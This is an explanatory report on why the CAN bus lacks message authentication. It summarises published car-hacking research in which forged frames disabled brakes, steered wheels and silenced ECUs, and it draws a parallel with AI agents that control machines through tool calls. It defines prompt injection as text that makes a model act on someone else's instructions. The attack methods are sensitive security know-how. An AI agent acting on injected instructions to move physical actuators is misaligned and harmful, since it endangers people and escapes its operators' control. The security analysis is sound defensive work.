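# Why the CAN bus has no message authentication, and what the Miller–Valasek car attacks imply for AI agents that control machines

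## How controllers on a CAN bus exchange messages

The Controller Area Network (CAN) is a set of rules for sending short digital messages over shared wires, and the computers inside a car usually use it to exchange data. The German supplier Robert Bosch GmbH started work on it in 1983 and presented it to car engineers in 1986. Almost every new passenger car built in Europe now has at least one CAN network, according to *History of CAN technology* by CAN in Automation, a group of CAN equipment makers and users. Elevators, medical devices and robots also use CAN. A CAN message carries a label for its subject but no proof of where it came from. The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek made this omission widely known in the summer of 2015, when they remotely attacked an unmodified Jeep.

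### Why the computers share a bus

An electronic control unit, or ECU, is a small computer that reads sensors or drives actuators. A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as wheel speed or brake pedal position, into a number. An actuator, such as a brake pump, steering motor or valve, turns a command into physical action. Foster and Koscher (2015), in *Exploring Controller Area Networks*, trace the first engine ECUs to stricter emissions limits. By reading several sensors, the unit could keep the mix of air and fuel within a narrow range.

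As cars gained more ECUs, each one had more use for data from the others. A transmission ECU can request less torque from the engine ECU during a gear change, which makes the shift smoother and reduces clutch wear. An airbag ECU can have the engine ECU shut off the fuel pump after a crash. In one car that Foster and Koscher examined, the radio read the speed messages from the anti-lock braking unit and adjusted its volume to match. The radio also produced the click of the turn signal, which in older cars came from a relay.

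With separate wiring, each of these signals needs its own wire. *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis* (Davis, Burns and colleagues, 2007) reports that Mercedes, BMW, Audi and VW cars each had five or fewer networked ECUs at the start of the 1990s and around 40 by the turn of the millennium. At that scale, point-to-point wiring meant hundreds of connections and tens of kilograms of copper. A VW Phaeton had more than 2,500 distinct signals. A bus replaces most of those wires with one line that all the ECUs share.

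A car usually has several such buses. In the arrangement Davis and colleagues describe, engine, transmission and chassis ECUs share fast buses at 500 kbit/s (500,000 bits per second), while doors, seats and climate control share slower ones at 100 or 125 kbit/s. A gateway between them decides which messages pass from one bus to another.

When a driver presses the brake pedal, for example, one electronic control unit (ECU) reads the pedal switch and sends a message over the bus to report the press. The ECU that controls the rear lights receives the message, detects that the value has changed, and turns the brake lights on. This takes a few tens of milliseconds. Some engine and stability signals have tighter time limits and are sent as often as every 5 milliseconds.

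### One frame, field by field

Engineers call anything attached to the bus a node and each message a frame. At any moment the bus is in one of two states, which Bosch's *CAN Specification Version 2.0* (1991) calls "dominant" and "recessive". A dominant bit normally stands for 0 and a recessive bit for 1. If one node sends a dominant bit while others send recessive bits, the bus is dominant, and every node reads 0.

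On the usual two-wire bus, a difference of at least 0.9 volts between the wires counts as dominant and a difference of at most 0.5 volts as recessive (Wagner, Basels and colleagues, 2025, *CAIBA*). A sender applies a voltage only for dominant bits. For recessive bits, resistors bring the wires' voltages back together, so a dominant bit from one sender overrides a recessive bit from another. Much of what follows, including priority and acknowledgement, depends on this.

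Bosch defines four types of frame. Data frames carry data, remote frames request data, error frames report a fault, and overload frames create a short delay. The data frame is the one that moves actuators. In its base format, with a full eight bytes of data, it looks like this:

| Field | Bits | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Start of frame | 1 | A dominant bit; all nodes align their timing to its leading edge |
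| Identifier | 11 | What the data are about, and the priority of the frame |
| Remote request bit | 1 | Dominant in a data frame, recessive in a request for data |
| Control field | 6 | Two format bits and a 4-bit count of the data bytes |
| Data field | 64 | The data themselves (a frame may carry anything from 0 to 8 bytes) |
| CRC | 15 | A checksum over all the fields above |
| CRC delimiter | 1 | Always recessive |
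| Acknowledgement slot | 1 | Recessive from the sender; receivers overwrite it |
| Acknowledgement delimiter | 1 | Always recessive |
| End of frame | 7 | Always recessive |
| Gap before the next frame | 3 | Always recessive |
| **Total** | **111** | |

An extended format has 29-bit identifiers and is otherwise much the same. (Two later generations, CAN FD and CAN XL, raise the limit on data to 64 and 2,048 bytes.)

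The length on the wire is often more than 111 bits because the sender adds extra bits. CAN has no separate clock line, so receivers keep time by realigning to the changes between 0 and 1 in the signal. They would have nothing to align to during a long run of identical bits, and a run of six identical bits also signals an error on the bus. The sender therefore inserts one bit of the opposite value after every five identical bits, and the receivers remove it. Engineers call this bit stuffing.

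Davis and colleagues calculate the most bits that stuffing can add. Stuffing applies from the start of the frame to the end of the CRC, which is 98 bits for a frame with eight data bytes. The first stuff bit can come after five identical bits. Because a stuff bit also counts as the first bit of the next run, four more identical bits are then enough to force another. That gives at most 97/4 stuff bits, rounded down to 24, which raises the total from 111 to 135 bits. For a base frame with *s* data bytes, their formula for the maximum total simplifies to 55 + 10*s* bits.

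At 500 kbit/s, each bit lasts 2 microseconds. A frame carrying eight bytes of data, with the gap after it, takes 222 to 270 microseconds, so the bus can carry roughly 3,700 to 4,500 such frames per second.

### When two nodes start together

A node with a message to send waits until the bus is free and then starts transmitting, without a central controller assigning turns. When two nodes start at the same moment, the identifier determines which of them continues, in a process called arbitration.

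Suppose node A has a frame with identifier 300 and node B has one with identifier 340, both invented for this example. Each node sends its identifier as 11 bits, highest bit first, and reads the bus after every bit.

| Bit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node A (300) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Node B (340) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | stops | | | | | |
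| Bus | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two identifiers agree for the first four bits, so each node reads back what it sent. At the fifth bit, A sends a 0 and B sends a 1. The 0 is dominant, so B reads a 0 where it sent a 1. Under Bosch's rules, B must then stop without sending another bit. It receives A's frame instead and tries again once the bus is free. A's frame is neither delayed nor corrupted. Because a 0 overrides a 1 and nodes send the most significant bit first, the lower identifier always wins.

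Arbitration only works if a bit from one end of the bus reaches the other end before the bit is over, so a faster bus has to be shorter. Davis and colleagues give a limit of about 40 metres at 1 Mbit/s, or 500 metres at 125 kbit/s.

Once a frame wins the bus, it is sent in full, even if a more urgent frame is waiting. On a 500 kbit/s bus with only base frames, the most urgent frame can therefore take up to 540 microseconds from the moment it is ready to send, with up to 270 spent waiting for a less urgent frame to finish and up to 270 on its own transmission. The worst case is harder to calculate for lower-priority frames, and the field got it wrong for over a decade. Carmakers had relied on tools built on the standard method, which dated from 1994. Davis and colleagues showed that this method could approve a bus on which messages would miss their deadlines. Their counterexample has three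 messages of 1 millisecond each. The old method gave the least urgent message a worst case of 3 milliseconds, within its deadline of 3.25, but the true figure is 3.5. The first copy of that message delays the two more urgent ones, which then delay its second copy.

The corrected method assumes a fixed list of messages, each assigned to one node and each with a minimum interval between copies. Its guarantee holds as long as every node sends only its own messages and no more often than planned, but the CAN protocol does not enforce either condition.

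### Which frames a node acts on

Every node receives every frame. Frames carry no address, so each node selects them by identifier, which in Bosch's words "describes the meaning of the data". Several nodes can act on the same frame in different ways. In an example from the University of Aberdeen's *The Controller Area Network (CAN) Link Layer*, one node lights an LED to show that someone has pressed a button, while another moves an actuator in response to the same press.

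This selection is called acceptance filtering, and the CAN controller chip can do it before the ECU's main processor handles the frame. A filter consists of a reference identifier and a mask. The frame's identifier must match the reference at every bit where the mask has a 1, and the other bits can have any value. For example, if the reference is again 300, or 00100101100 in binary, and the mask has zeros only in its last four places, the filter accepts every identifier that begins with 0010010. These are the sixteen numbers from 288 to 303.

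A filter spares the node's processor from handling frames the node has no use for. It cannot verify who sent a frame, because it compares a number that the sender wrote into it, and any sender can write any number.

This scheme makes a network easy to extend. Bosch lists among its benefits that designers can add nodes without changing the hardware or software of existing ones. CAN in Automation's *Controller Area Network classic (CAN CC)* limits this claim to nodes that only receive. A new sender needs identifiers that no other node uses, and its traffic leaves less bus time for the others. Designers should plan for both, but CAN does not enforce this, so a sender that someone attaches without telling them will still work.

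### Acknowledgement, checksum and the removal of faulty nodes

Electromagnetic interference in a car can flip bits in a message in transit. As Nasri, Gujarati and Brandenburg describe, controllers on the bus check each message with a checksum, and the sender transmits it again if the check fails. Bosch built a good deal of error handling into the protocol for this purpose.

The checksum is a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. The sender takes the bits of the frame, from the start up to the end of the data, appends fifteen zeros, and treats the result as one binary number. It divides that number by a fixed divisor, using arithmetic without carries, and puts the 15-bit remainder in the CRC field. The receivers do the same division on the bits they received and compare their remainder with the one in the CRC field. In the notation of Bosch's specification, the divisor is the polynomial x¹⁵ + x¹⁴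 + x¹⁰ + x⁸ + x⁷ + x⁴ + x³ + 1.

In a scaled-down example, the data bits are 1101 and the divisor is 1011. The sender appends three zeros to the data to get 1101000, then divides by 1011 using carry-free arithmetic, in which subtracting means comparing bit by bit and writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. The remainder is 001, so the sender transmits 1101 followed by 001. If interference turns the second data bit into a 0, the receiver gets 1001, for which the correct remainder is 110. That does not match the 001 that arrived, so the receiver rejects the message.

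According to Bosch, CAN's error-detection mechanisms together catch up to five randomly placed bit errors in a message, any odd number of bit errors, and any burst of errors shorter than 15 bits. Bosch puts the probability of an undetected corrupted message below 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ times the rate at which messages are corrupted.

But in the small example above, someone who wants the receiver to accept 1001 can do the same division, get 110, and send 1001 followed by 110. The receiver's check passes because the message is correctly formed. The calculation needs only the data and the divisor, and the divisor is published. Every CAN chip does this calculation for every frame it sends, whatever the frame contains. Receivers can use the CRC to detect frames damaged by interference, but it was never meant to identify the sender.

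Controllers make four other checks besides the CRC. The sender compares each bit on the bus with the bit it sent, and outside arbitration a difference means an error. Receivers look for six identical bits in a row where stuffing should have prevented them, and check that the fixed fields have the required values. The sender also checks for an acknowledgement.

Acknowledgement also relies on the dominant bit. The sender leaves the acknowledgement slot recessive, and every node that has received the frame with a matching CRC writes a dominant bit there at the same time. The sender can tell that at least one node received the frame intact, but not which nodes did, how many, or whether any of them had a use for the data.

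A node that finds an error normally sends six dominant bits in a row. This deliberately breaks the stuffing rule, so every other node detects an error too, and they all discard the frame. The sender tries again as soon as it wins arbitration. The interruption lasts at most 31 bit times, plus the time to resend the frame. As a result, either every node accepts a frame or none does.

Under that arrangement, a broken node could wrongly detect errors in every message and stop all traffic. Each node therefore keeps two error counters, one for sending and one for receiving, and limits its own activity when they climb. With a few exceptions, a failed transmission adds 8 to the sending counter and a successful one subtracts 1, so the counter drifts upwards if more than about one transmission in nine fails.

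When either counter reaches 128, the node becomes "error passive". It can still send and receive frames, but it reports errors with recessive bits, which cannot destroy another node's frame. When the sending counter reaches 256, which takes 32 consecutive failed transmissions if the counter starts at zero, the node goes "bus off" and stops influencing the bus. It may rejoin with both counters at zero after it has seen 128 sequences of 11 consecutive recessive bits, which takes about 2.8 milliseconds on a silent 500 kbit/s bus.

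These mechanisms guard very well against loose connectors, failing chips and electrical noise. But the counters track transmission errors, so if a node sends false speed readings in perfect frames, its counters will stay at or near zero and the automatic disconnection will never trigger.

### Who sent the frame

No field in the table is reserved for the sender's identity. The start, format, length, delimiter and end fields work the same way for every sender. The data field holds whatever the application puts in it, and the CRC is calculated from the other bits. Bosch calls a unit the "transmitter" only while it is sending a message. The unit stops being the transmitter when the bus goes idle or when it loses arbitration.

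The identifier is the one field that can be mistaken for proof of who sent a frame. The Linux kernel documentation's *SocketCAN* page advises programmers to treat it as "a kind of source address". Two nodes must not use the same identifier, since arbitration could not separate them, so designers assign each one to a specific ECU. A frame with an identifier assigned to the brake-pedal ECU therefore came from that ECU, as long as all the nodes follow the plan. But the plan is in the carmaker's design documents, and the receiving chip cannot check a frame against it. A frame sent by a node other than the one meant to send it (a forged frame, from here on) is bit for bit the same as a real one.

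Foster and Koscher write that each node can send arbitrary frames and the others cannot verify the sender. Some systems put the sender's identity in the identifier or the data, but a forger can copy that too. One can sometimes infer the true sender by measuring small differences in voltage or timing between ECUs. Wagner and colleagues review a number of systems that do this, but these are additions to the bus and not part of the CAN protocol.

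### Four things one might want to know about a braking message

It is tempting to say that CAN messages lack "security" and leave it there. The word covers several different properties, and a system can have one and lack the next. Suppose that an ECU with a forward-facing camera detects an obstacle and sends the brake controller a frame requesting firm braking. (This too is an illustration, and real cars divide the work in various ways.)

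*Integrity* means that a request arrives unchanged. It is lost if, for example, interference turns a request for light braking into one for full braking. The CRC reliably detects accidental changes, but it doesn't protect against deliberate ones, because an attacker can change the data and compute a new CRC to match.

*Authenticity* means that the request really came from the camera ECU and not from, say, a radio with altered software. Classical CAN does not provide it. The usual remedy is message authentication, in which the sender computes a short value, called a tag, from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks the tag with its own copy of the key. A node without the key can compute a valid CRC, but can produce a valid tag only by a lucky guess. A valid tag doesn't show which key holder computed it, so if a dozen ECUs share the key, any one of them can pose as any other,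 as Wagner and colleagues point out.

*Freshness* means that the request is current. Someone could record the camera ECU's frame during an emergency stop and replay it a week later on an empty motorway. The replayed frame would be identical to the original, so its tag would still be valid. To prevent this, the sender and receiver include a counter or a time, called a freshness value, when they calculate the tag, and the receiver rejects values that it has already seen or that are too old.

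*Authorization* is the decision whether an identified sender may take a particular action now. Suppose that the braking request comes from the parking assistant instead, and that it is unaltered, authentic and a few milliseconds old. A designer may well want the brake controller to obey the parking assistant at walking pace but ignore it at 120 km/h. The controller cannot make that distinction from a tag alone. It needs a rule about which ECU may request what, and under which conditions, and it can apply that rule only if it can establish which ECU sent the request.

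Classical CAN gives a receiver only the first of the four properties, and only against accidents. Designers can add the other three in software above the bus, but an ECU that relies on the frame alone will accept a braking request from anything that can transmit on the bus.

### The same question about AI agents

A similar chain of messages now begins with an *AI agent*, a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A *tool call* is a structured request from the model, such as a function name and the values to pass to it, that ordinary software executes. A *tool server* is the program that offers the tools and holds the credentials to run them. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Prompt injection* is text in the material a model reads, such as a web page or a maintenance log,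 that makes it act on someone else's instructions. When the tools can move a vehicle, a robot or an industrial valve, a tool call ends in physical action, often through a controller that receives its commands over a bus like CAN. The question for the rest of the report is whether anything along that path checks who requested the action and whether they are allowed to, or whether each receiver acts on any well-formed request, as an ECU does on a CAN bus.

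## Why the designers left authentication out

An ECU acts on any well-formed frame because of choices a small group of Bosch engineers made in the 1980s. Their public patent and specification show which problems they wanted to solve. Later authors wrote many of today's explanations, after cars had links to the outside world and researchers had started to attack them.

### From three control units to an ISO standard

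In the early 1980s Bosch wanted the electronic units for a car's engine, automatic transmission and anti-skid brakes to work together. Uwe Kiencke, who started the CAN project, and Kytölä write in *CAN, a Ten Years' Anniversarial Review* (1996) that wiring the units directly to each other stopped making sense as they had more to exchange. One central computer would have needed a very powerful processor, and a single failure could have disabled every function at once.

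The remaining option was a network, but no existing one suited a car. Kiencke began a new protocol in 1983. According to CAN in Automation, the main aim was to make new functions possible, and the saving in wire was a by-product. Mercedes-Benz engineers and Intel, the likely chip maker, joined while Bosch was still writing the specification. Kiencke, Dais and Litschel presented the result in *Automotive Serial Controller Area Network* to the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) in Detroit in February 1986.

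Intel delivered the first CAN controller chip, the 82526, in mid-1987, two months ahead of schedule. In 1991 Mercedes-Benz used CAN in its S-class to link five control units at 500 kbit/s, and Bosch published version 2.0 of the specification. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published CAN as ISO 11898 in November 1993, after disputes over a rival network from French carmakers. (Kiencke and Kytölä give 1994 as the year the process ended.)

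### The faults they planned for

The SAE paper's abstract promises "safe operation in noisy automotive environments". The patent, which Bosch first filed in Germany in February 1985, gives a longer account of the requirements. Its five inventors include the SAE paper's three authors. *Method for operating a data processing system* (Botzenhardt, Dais and colleagues, 1991) describes a car as a place of "extremely heavy interference", most of it in bursts that damage several bits at once.

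They describe how this noise may reach only part of the wiring, so that some units receive a good copy of a message while others receive a damaged one. If the units with the good copy acted on it, they would be out of sync with the rest. In networks where only one station at a time has permission to send, noise can also destroy that permission or cause two stations to have it at once.

The other concern was that a unit with a hardware or software failure might send a high-priority message without pause and lock all the others out. The inventors claim two remedies: a cap on each unit's share of the bus, and automatic disconnection after a set number of error reports. Automatic disconnection became the "bus off" rule, but the 1991 specification has no cap on a unit's share of the bus.

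Neither the patent nor the specification deals with a sender that deliberately transmits false messages, and neither provides for a secret key. The measures that the specification lists under "Safety" are error detection, error signalling and self-checking. Bosch opens the specification by promising "a very high level of security", perhaps meaning safety, since German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both. A receiver treats a message as "valid" if it shows no error up to the next-to-last bit of the frame.

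CAN works extremely well by that standard. Groza and Murvay, in *Higher Layer Authentication for Broadcast in Controller Area Networks* (2011), consider a car that runs eight hours a day and suffers a transmission error every 0.7 seconds. They put the rate of undetected errors at about one in a thousand years. Multiplying the car's roughly 15 million errors a year by Bosch's own bound, 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹, gives a similar result of 0.0007 undetected errors a year, or one in roughly 1,400 years.

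The fault model is the best-documented reason for the missing authentication, and it may be sufficient. Engineers rarely build a defence against a threat they haven't listed. But the fault model had a gap even for accidents, since a programming mistake could make a healthy unit send correctly formed frames under another unit's identifier. An attacker can also exploit the defences against accidents. As the security company VicOne explains in *Disassembling the Design*, someone who deliberately causes enough errors can make a healthy unit disconnect itself.

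### Cost and deadlines

Cost was a concern from the start. Kiencke and Kytölä write that carmakers would accept CAN only if its hardware cost an order of magnitude less than that of comparable factory networks. In *Serial Bus Structures for Automotive Applications*, Philips and Signetics had already judged office-style local area networks too expensive for cars. *In-Vehicle Networking*, which Phail and Arnett presented at the 1986 congress, listed lower cost and minimal processor load among the goals for a car network.

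The chips were therefore small. For simple jobs such as switches and lamps, Kiencke and Dais reduced the CAN hardware to handling individual bits, so that it could fit on a cheap microcontroller without making the chip much larger (*Application Specific Microcontroller for Multiplex Wiring*, 1987). The more capable design in the patent has 64 bytes of memory for all the messages a unit sends and receives. One 128-bit key would take 16 bytes, a quarter of that memory.

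Cryptography would therefore have used a noticeable share of the available resources, but neither the patent nor Kiencke's review ten years later describes authentication as something the designers considered and lacked the resources for. The constraint has eased since then, but CAN in Automation (2025) still describes security in embedded systems as a trade-off against processing resources.

Botzenhardt and colleagues also wanted the line to become free for an important message within about 200 microseconds. They rejected Ethernet, the office network, because a single message occupied it for at least 580 microseconds and stations that collided had to retry after random waits. The 200-microsecond requirement explains CAN's short frames and its arbitration.

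Delay is a weaker explanation for the lack of authentication, because it depends on the method. Groza and Murvay report that a public-key signature, which a receiver can check without holding any secret, would take tens or hundreds of milliseconds in their setting. That is far too long for a signal that a unit sends every 5 milliseconds. A tag made with a shared secret key is several orders of magnitude faster. Millisecond deadlines therefore rule out a signature on every message, but they allow a tag if the bus has room for it.

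### What a tag does to the traffic

According to the patent, the designers kept messages short because control units mostly exchange measured values and intermediate results, which fit in a few bytes. The argument that short messages leave no room for authentication came later. *CANAuth* (Van Herrewege, Singelee and Verbauwhede) points out that an authentication tag cannot follow the data in a frame that is already full, that putting it in the data field leaves less room for data, and that spreading it over several frames weakens the real-time guarantees.

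A full-length 128-bit tag takes up 16 bytes, twice the largest payload of a classical CAN frame. The table shows the bus time needed to send it, assuming base frames with the most bit stuffing possible, a 500 kbit/s bus and one message every 5 milliseconds. The freshness value is a 4-byte counter.

| Content of the message | Total bytes | Frames | Bits | Time on the bus | Share of the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
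| 8 data bytes | 8 | 1 | 135 | 270 µs | 5.4% |
| 8 data bytes and a tag | 24 | 3 | 405 | 810 µs | 16.2% |
| 8 data bytes, a tag and a freshness value | 28 | 4 | 500 | 1,000 µs | 20% |
| 2 data bytes | 2 | 1 | 75 | 150 µs | 3% |
| 2 data bytes and a tag | 18 | 3 | 345 | 690 µs | 13.8% |

The tag needs two more frames, so it triples the traffic for a full message. The increase is larger for short messages, and two bytes of data with a tag take 4.6 times as many bits as the data alone. Six different full messages, each sent every 5 milliseconds, use about 32% of a bus's capacity without tags and 97% with them, which leaves almost nothing for other units. If freshness values are added as well, the messages no longer fit.

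Some schemes need even more frames. Groza and Murvay studied one in which the sender tags each message using a key that it reveals only afterwards, so receivers need no shared secret in advance. The key takes at least two frames and the tag at least two more, so each frame of useful data needs at least four frames of security data.

These numbers are a strong argument against putting a full-length tag on every message, but a designer could still protect only the important messages or send only part of each tag. CAN FD later raised the payload limit to 64 bytes, enough for a 16-byte tag and 48 bytes of data, yet the layer diagram that Bosch (2011) published for it again lists error detection and fault confinement but no authentication. General Motors and Bosch had begun work on CAN FD in early 2011, mainly to speed up software downloads to ECUs at the end of the production line. According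 to CAN in Automation's *Cybersecurity for CAN*, all three generations of the basic protocol leave security to additional measures.

### Labels without senders

Carmakers sell each model with many options, so the number of units on the bus varies from car to car. Botzenhardt and colleagues wanted the existing units to keep running the same program when someone added another. They criticised the existing DDB network, in which each message carried the addresses of both its sender and its receiver. If a new unit needed data that was already on the bus, the older units had to add its address to their lists and send the data again. If messages are labelled by content instead, the new unit can read that data without any change to the older units.

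Strictly, this is an argument against naming the receiver. A sender's address would not have forced anyone to send data twice, but the designers left out both addresses. A sender's address alone would not have stopped a forger, but a receiver could have used it to look up the sender's key. The designers also wanted to be able to add units freely, and keys would have made that harder. A new unit would need the secret key for every message it had to check, so someone would have to load keys in the factory and again in the workshop after a repair. Of all the trade-offs in the patent, this one comes closest to a direct conflict with authentication, but the inventors did not give it as a reason.

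Broadcasting also complicates authentication. The inventors wanted several units to receive a message at the same instant so that they could respond together. If each of five receivers had its own key, the sender would have to compute five tags and transmit ten extra frames. Sharing one key across the whole group avoids this, but any member can then pose as the sender.

Receivers can't easily challenge a sender either. In many security protocols, the receiver sends a fresh random number and waits for the right answer. On CAN, every kind of reply needs its own identifier, and Van Herrewege and colleagues calculate that *n* nodes replying to *m* kinds of message need *n* × *m* identifiers. Forty ECUs that each reply to 50 kinds of message would need 2,000, nearly all of the 2,032 in the base format.

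### The sealed car

The most familiar explanation is that nobody could reach the bus from outside. In a 2017 editorial for the CAN Newsletter, Holger Zeltwanger of CAN in Automation compares a car's interfaces to a house's doors and windows, and writes that locks used to be unnecessary "because the in-vehicle networks were not accessible from outside". Groza and Murvay similarly describe a traditional view that controllers work inside a secure perimeter.

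In the 1980s, anyone who wanted to send a forged frame had to get at the wiring, and a person with that access could damage the brakes directly. That is a reasonable argument for leaving authentication out, but the patent and the 1991 specification don't contain it or mention who can reach the bus. Calling the sealed car an "assumption" suggests that the designers weighed the risk and set it aside, but it seems more likely that the question never came up.

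The openings for attack were already visible by 1996. Kiencke and Kytölä recommend CAN for diagnosis and for connecting the controls of mobile communication units. They also expect a "co-pilot system" that would need brakes and steering with electrical interfaces. They worry that CAN might respond too slowly for that system, but they do not mention attacks.

According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *CAN bus history*, European Directive 98/69/EC introduced on-board diagnostics alongside the Euro 3 emission limits. A workshop tester plugs into the car's diagnostic port and exchanges messages with the ECUs, using CAN or another protocol. Other devices fit the same port. Engineers from the chip maker NXP, writing in the CAN Newsletter, discuss both testers and accessories that the carmaker does not control. Connecting a device still required physical access to the car, but no longer required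 cutting into the wiring.

Telematics, the radio links that connect a car to phones, navigation services and the carmaker's servers, meant that attackers no longer needed physical access to the car. A unit with such a link gives them a way in if it can also send on the CAN bus, directly or through a gateway. The news report *Computer scientists work to prevent hackers from remotely controlling cars* (2016) describes a mid-range sedan whose music player software was connected to the bus. The security researcher Stephen Checkoway used that software and a smartphone to brake the car remotely at more than 100 km/h.

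Regulators no longer treat the car as a closed system. *Automotive cybersecurity CAN and lifecycle testing* (Weiss and Pukrop, 2026) describes how the UN regulation R155 and the standard ISO/SAE 21434 call on carmakers to manage security risks throughout a vehicle's life, from development to use on the road.

Driver assistance changed what an intruder could do once inside the car's network. CAN messages could carry commands from the beginning. The patent's claims cover "instructions for initiating actions" and data from anti-lock and anti-slip systems. But a command can only do what the car's actuators allow, and no message can turn a steering column that has no motor. Lane keeping and automatic parking need a motor that turns the wheels, and emergency braking needs a pump that builds pressure without a foot on the pedal. The ECUs that drive these parts have to accept requests from other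 computers while the driver does nothing, so they can no longer treat the absence of driver input as a sign that a request is false.

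## What controllers do when a forged frame arrives

Between 2010 and 2016, two groups of researchers plugged laptops into production cars and sent forged frames to the ECUs that control brakes, engines and steering. CAN delivered these frames like any others. Some ECUs carried out the forged requests at any speed, while others ignored them unless the car was in reverse or barely moving, because carmakers had programmed checks into those individual ECUs. Most of these checks seem intended to protect against faults and misuse in the workshop.

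### A sedan on a disused runway

Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, bought two 2009 sedans of the same unnamed model. They first tested ECUs on a laboratory bench, then sent frames to a complete car on jack stands. Finally, they drove it along a disused airport runway at up to 40 mph. A laptop plugged into the diagnostic port sent the frames, and a colleague in a chase car controlled the laptop wirelessly.

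The team had no design documents from the carmaker, so they recorded traffic to see which frames accompanied which actions, and they studied the software of some ECUs. They also used fuzzing, which means sending frames with partly random contents and watching what the car does. Fuzzing was enough to find many of the dangerous commands.

Forged frames could falsify the speedometer reading, lock the doors, sound the horn and stop the engine. They could also lock individual brakes or release them all. In a test on a runway, the car did not brake even when the driver pressed the pedal as hard as possible.

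Safeguards should have prevented some of this. The standards for the car's diagnostic protocol required ECUs to reject a command to stop communicating if the car was in an unsafe state, such as moving, but the researchers silenced ECUs at speed. The engine ECU was supposed to refuse new software while the engine was running, but it entered its programming mode and the engine stopped.

The ECU also protected sensitive diagnostic commands with a challenge, a number that the tester had to answer using a secret. The responses in this car were 16 bits long, so there were only 65,536 possibilities. At one guess every ten seconds, an attacker could try them all in about seven and a half days.

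The design also treated the fast bus, which connected the brakes and engine, as more trustworthy than the slow one. Only nodes on the fast bus were supposed to be able to reprogram a gateway between the two. But the telematics unit was connected to both buses and accepted new software from the slow one, so a node on the slow bus could reprogram it and send messages to the brakes through it.

### Parking assistance puts steering on the bus

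The researchers who tested the 2009 sedan could not control its steering. Miller and Valasek wanted to test steering too, so they picked two 2010 cars with parking assistance, a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius. The Prius also had lane keeping and automatic braking before a collision. *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units* (Valasek and Miller, 2014) describes this work, first published in 2013.

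Miller and Valasek forged two kinds of message, normal and diagnostic. ECUs exchange normal messages all the time while the car is in use. Diagnostic messages usually come from a mechanic's tester and are requests for an ECU to report a fault, run a test or accept new software. The table gives some of the results.

| Function | Condition for it to work | Effect of the forged frames |
|---|---|---|
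| Ford: steering for parking | Below about 5 mph | Turned the wheel to any position |
| Ford: brake bleeding (diagnostic) | Below about 5 mph | Left the driver without brakes |
| Ford: engine cut-off (diagnostic) | None | Stopped the engine at any speed |
| Prius: steering for parking | Reverse gear and low speed | Turned the wheel, and jerked it at any speed once the researchers had bypassed both conditions |
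| Prius: steering for lane keeping | No more than about 5 degrees | Turned the wheel up to that limit at any speed |
| Prius: collision braking | Correct counter and checksum | Stopped the car even with the accelerator fully pressed |
| Prius: fuel cut-off (diagnostic) | Car in park | Cut the fuel to the engine |

A command can do harm even if the controller accepts it only at low speed. One of the researchers crashed into the back of his garage while testing the brake-bleeding command.

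Forged frames could not control some functions because those functions did not depend on the bus. The Ford's accelerator pedal and cruise control buttons are wired directly to the engine ECU. A CAN message reports the pedal position, but it goes from the engine ECU to the anti-lock braking ECU, so changing it does not make the car go faster. Valasek and Miller found many messages like this, which only report information to other ECUs.

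In the Prius, by contrast, one ECU reads the pedal and sends the pedal's position to the engine ECU over CAN. The researchers had to splice a cable into the car's wiring to forge this message, because it doesn't reach the diagnostic port. Even then, the car accelerated for only a few seconds after the driver released the pedal, and only under certain conditions.

### Two versions of the same message

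When a forged frame arrives, the ECU that normally sends the message keeps sending it, so the receiver gets both versions under the same identifier. When Valasek and Miller sent the Ford's dashboard a forged frame indicating an open door, the warning appeared only briefly, presumably because the genuine message, which arrives about every two seconds, cleared it.

An attacker can outnumber the genuine messages by sending forged ones more often. In the Ford, Valasek and Miller sent forged speedometer messages at 10 to 20 times the normal rate. At those rates, 91% to 95% of the frames with that identifier are forged, so the latest value is nearly always the attacker's.

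The same approach worked on the Prius's brakes. Its collision-avoidance ECU kept reporting that no braking was needed, while the forged frames requested braking. The brake controller acted on whichever version arrived more often. This rule is harmless when each message has only one sender, as CAN network designers plan.

The two researchers next tested a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which handled conflicting frames better. Its brake controller turned off collision braking when some frames requested braking and others did not. The parking assistant also shut down when steering messages conflicted, although the wheel could move a little first.

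A controller that receives contradictory frames can detect that something is wrong, but it can't determine which of the two senders to ignore, so the only safe response is to turn off the function. For a driver on a motorway, losing automatic braking is much better than an unexpected emergency stop. But this response also lets anyone who can send contradictory frames disable the system that brakes before a collision.

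To avoid the conflict, the researchers used a diagnostic command to silence the ECU that sent the genuine messages, so the receiver got only forged frames. In 2015 this worked only at low speed, because the ECU ignored the command at higher speeds.

Flooding the bus with extra frames is also easy to detect. Valasek and Miller recorded 22 minutes of traffic on the Ford's fast bus, including starting, driving and braking, and found no diagnostic messages. One of the slower messages usually appeared twice a second, and never more than seven times a second. They proposed a monitor that would raise an alarm when a message's rate differed sharply from normal.

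A monitor like this needs no secret keys and no changes to existing ECUs. It would have more trouble with an attacker who silenced the genuine sender and then sent forged frames at the normal rate, though it could still detect the diagnostic command used to silence the sender.

### Why many ECUs ignore diagnostic commands at speed

Mechanics need to do things that would be dangerous on the road. They open valves to bleed trapped air from the brakes, and they may cut off fuel to individual cylinders to find a faulty one. Carmakers provide diagnostic commands for these jobs, but a CAN frame contains nothing an ECU could use to determine whether a workshop tester or a compromised radio sent it.

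Many ECUs therefore use the car's speed as a substitute. They ignore diagnostic commands above roughly 5 to 10 mph, on the reasonable assumption that nobody is repairing a car at that speed. This is a plausibility check, in which the receiver tests whether a command makes sense given the speed, the other messages and the state of the machine. It is a crude form of authorization that limits when a command works but not who can send it.

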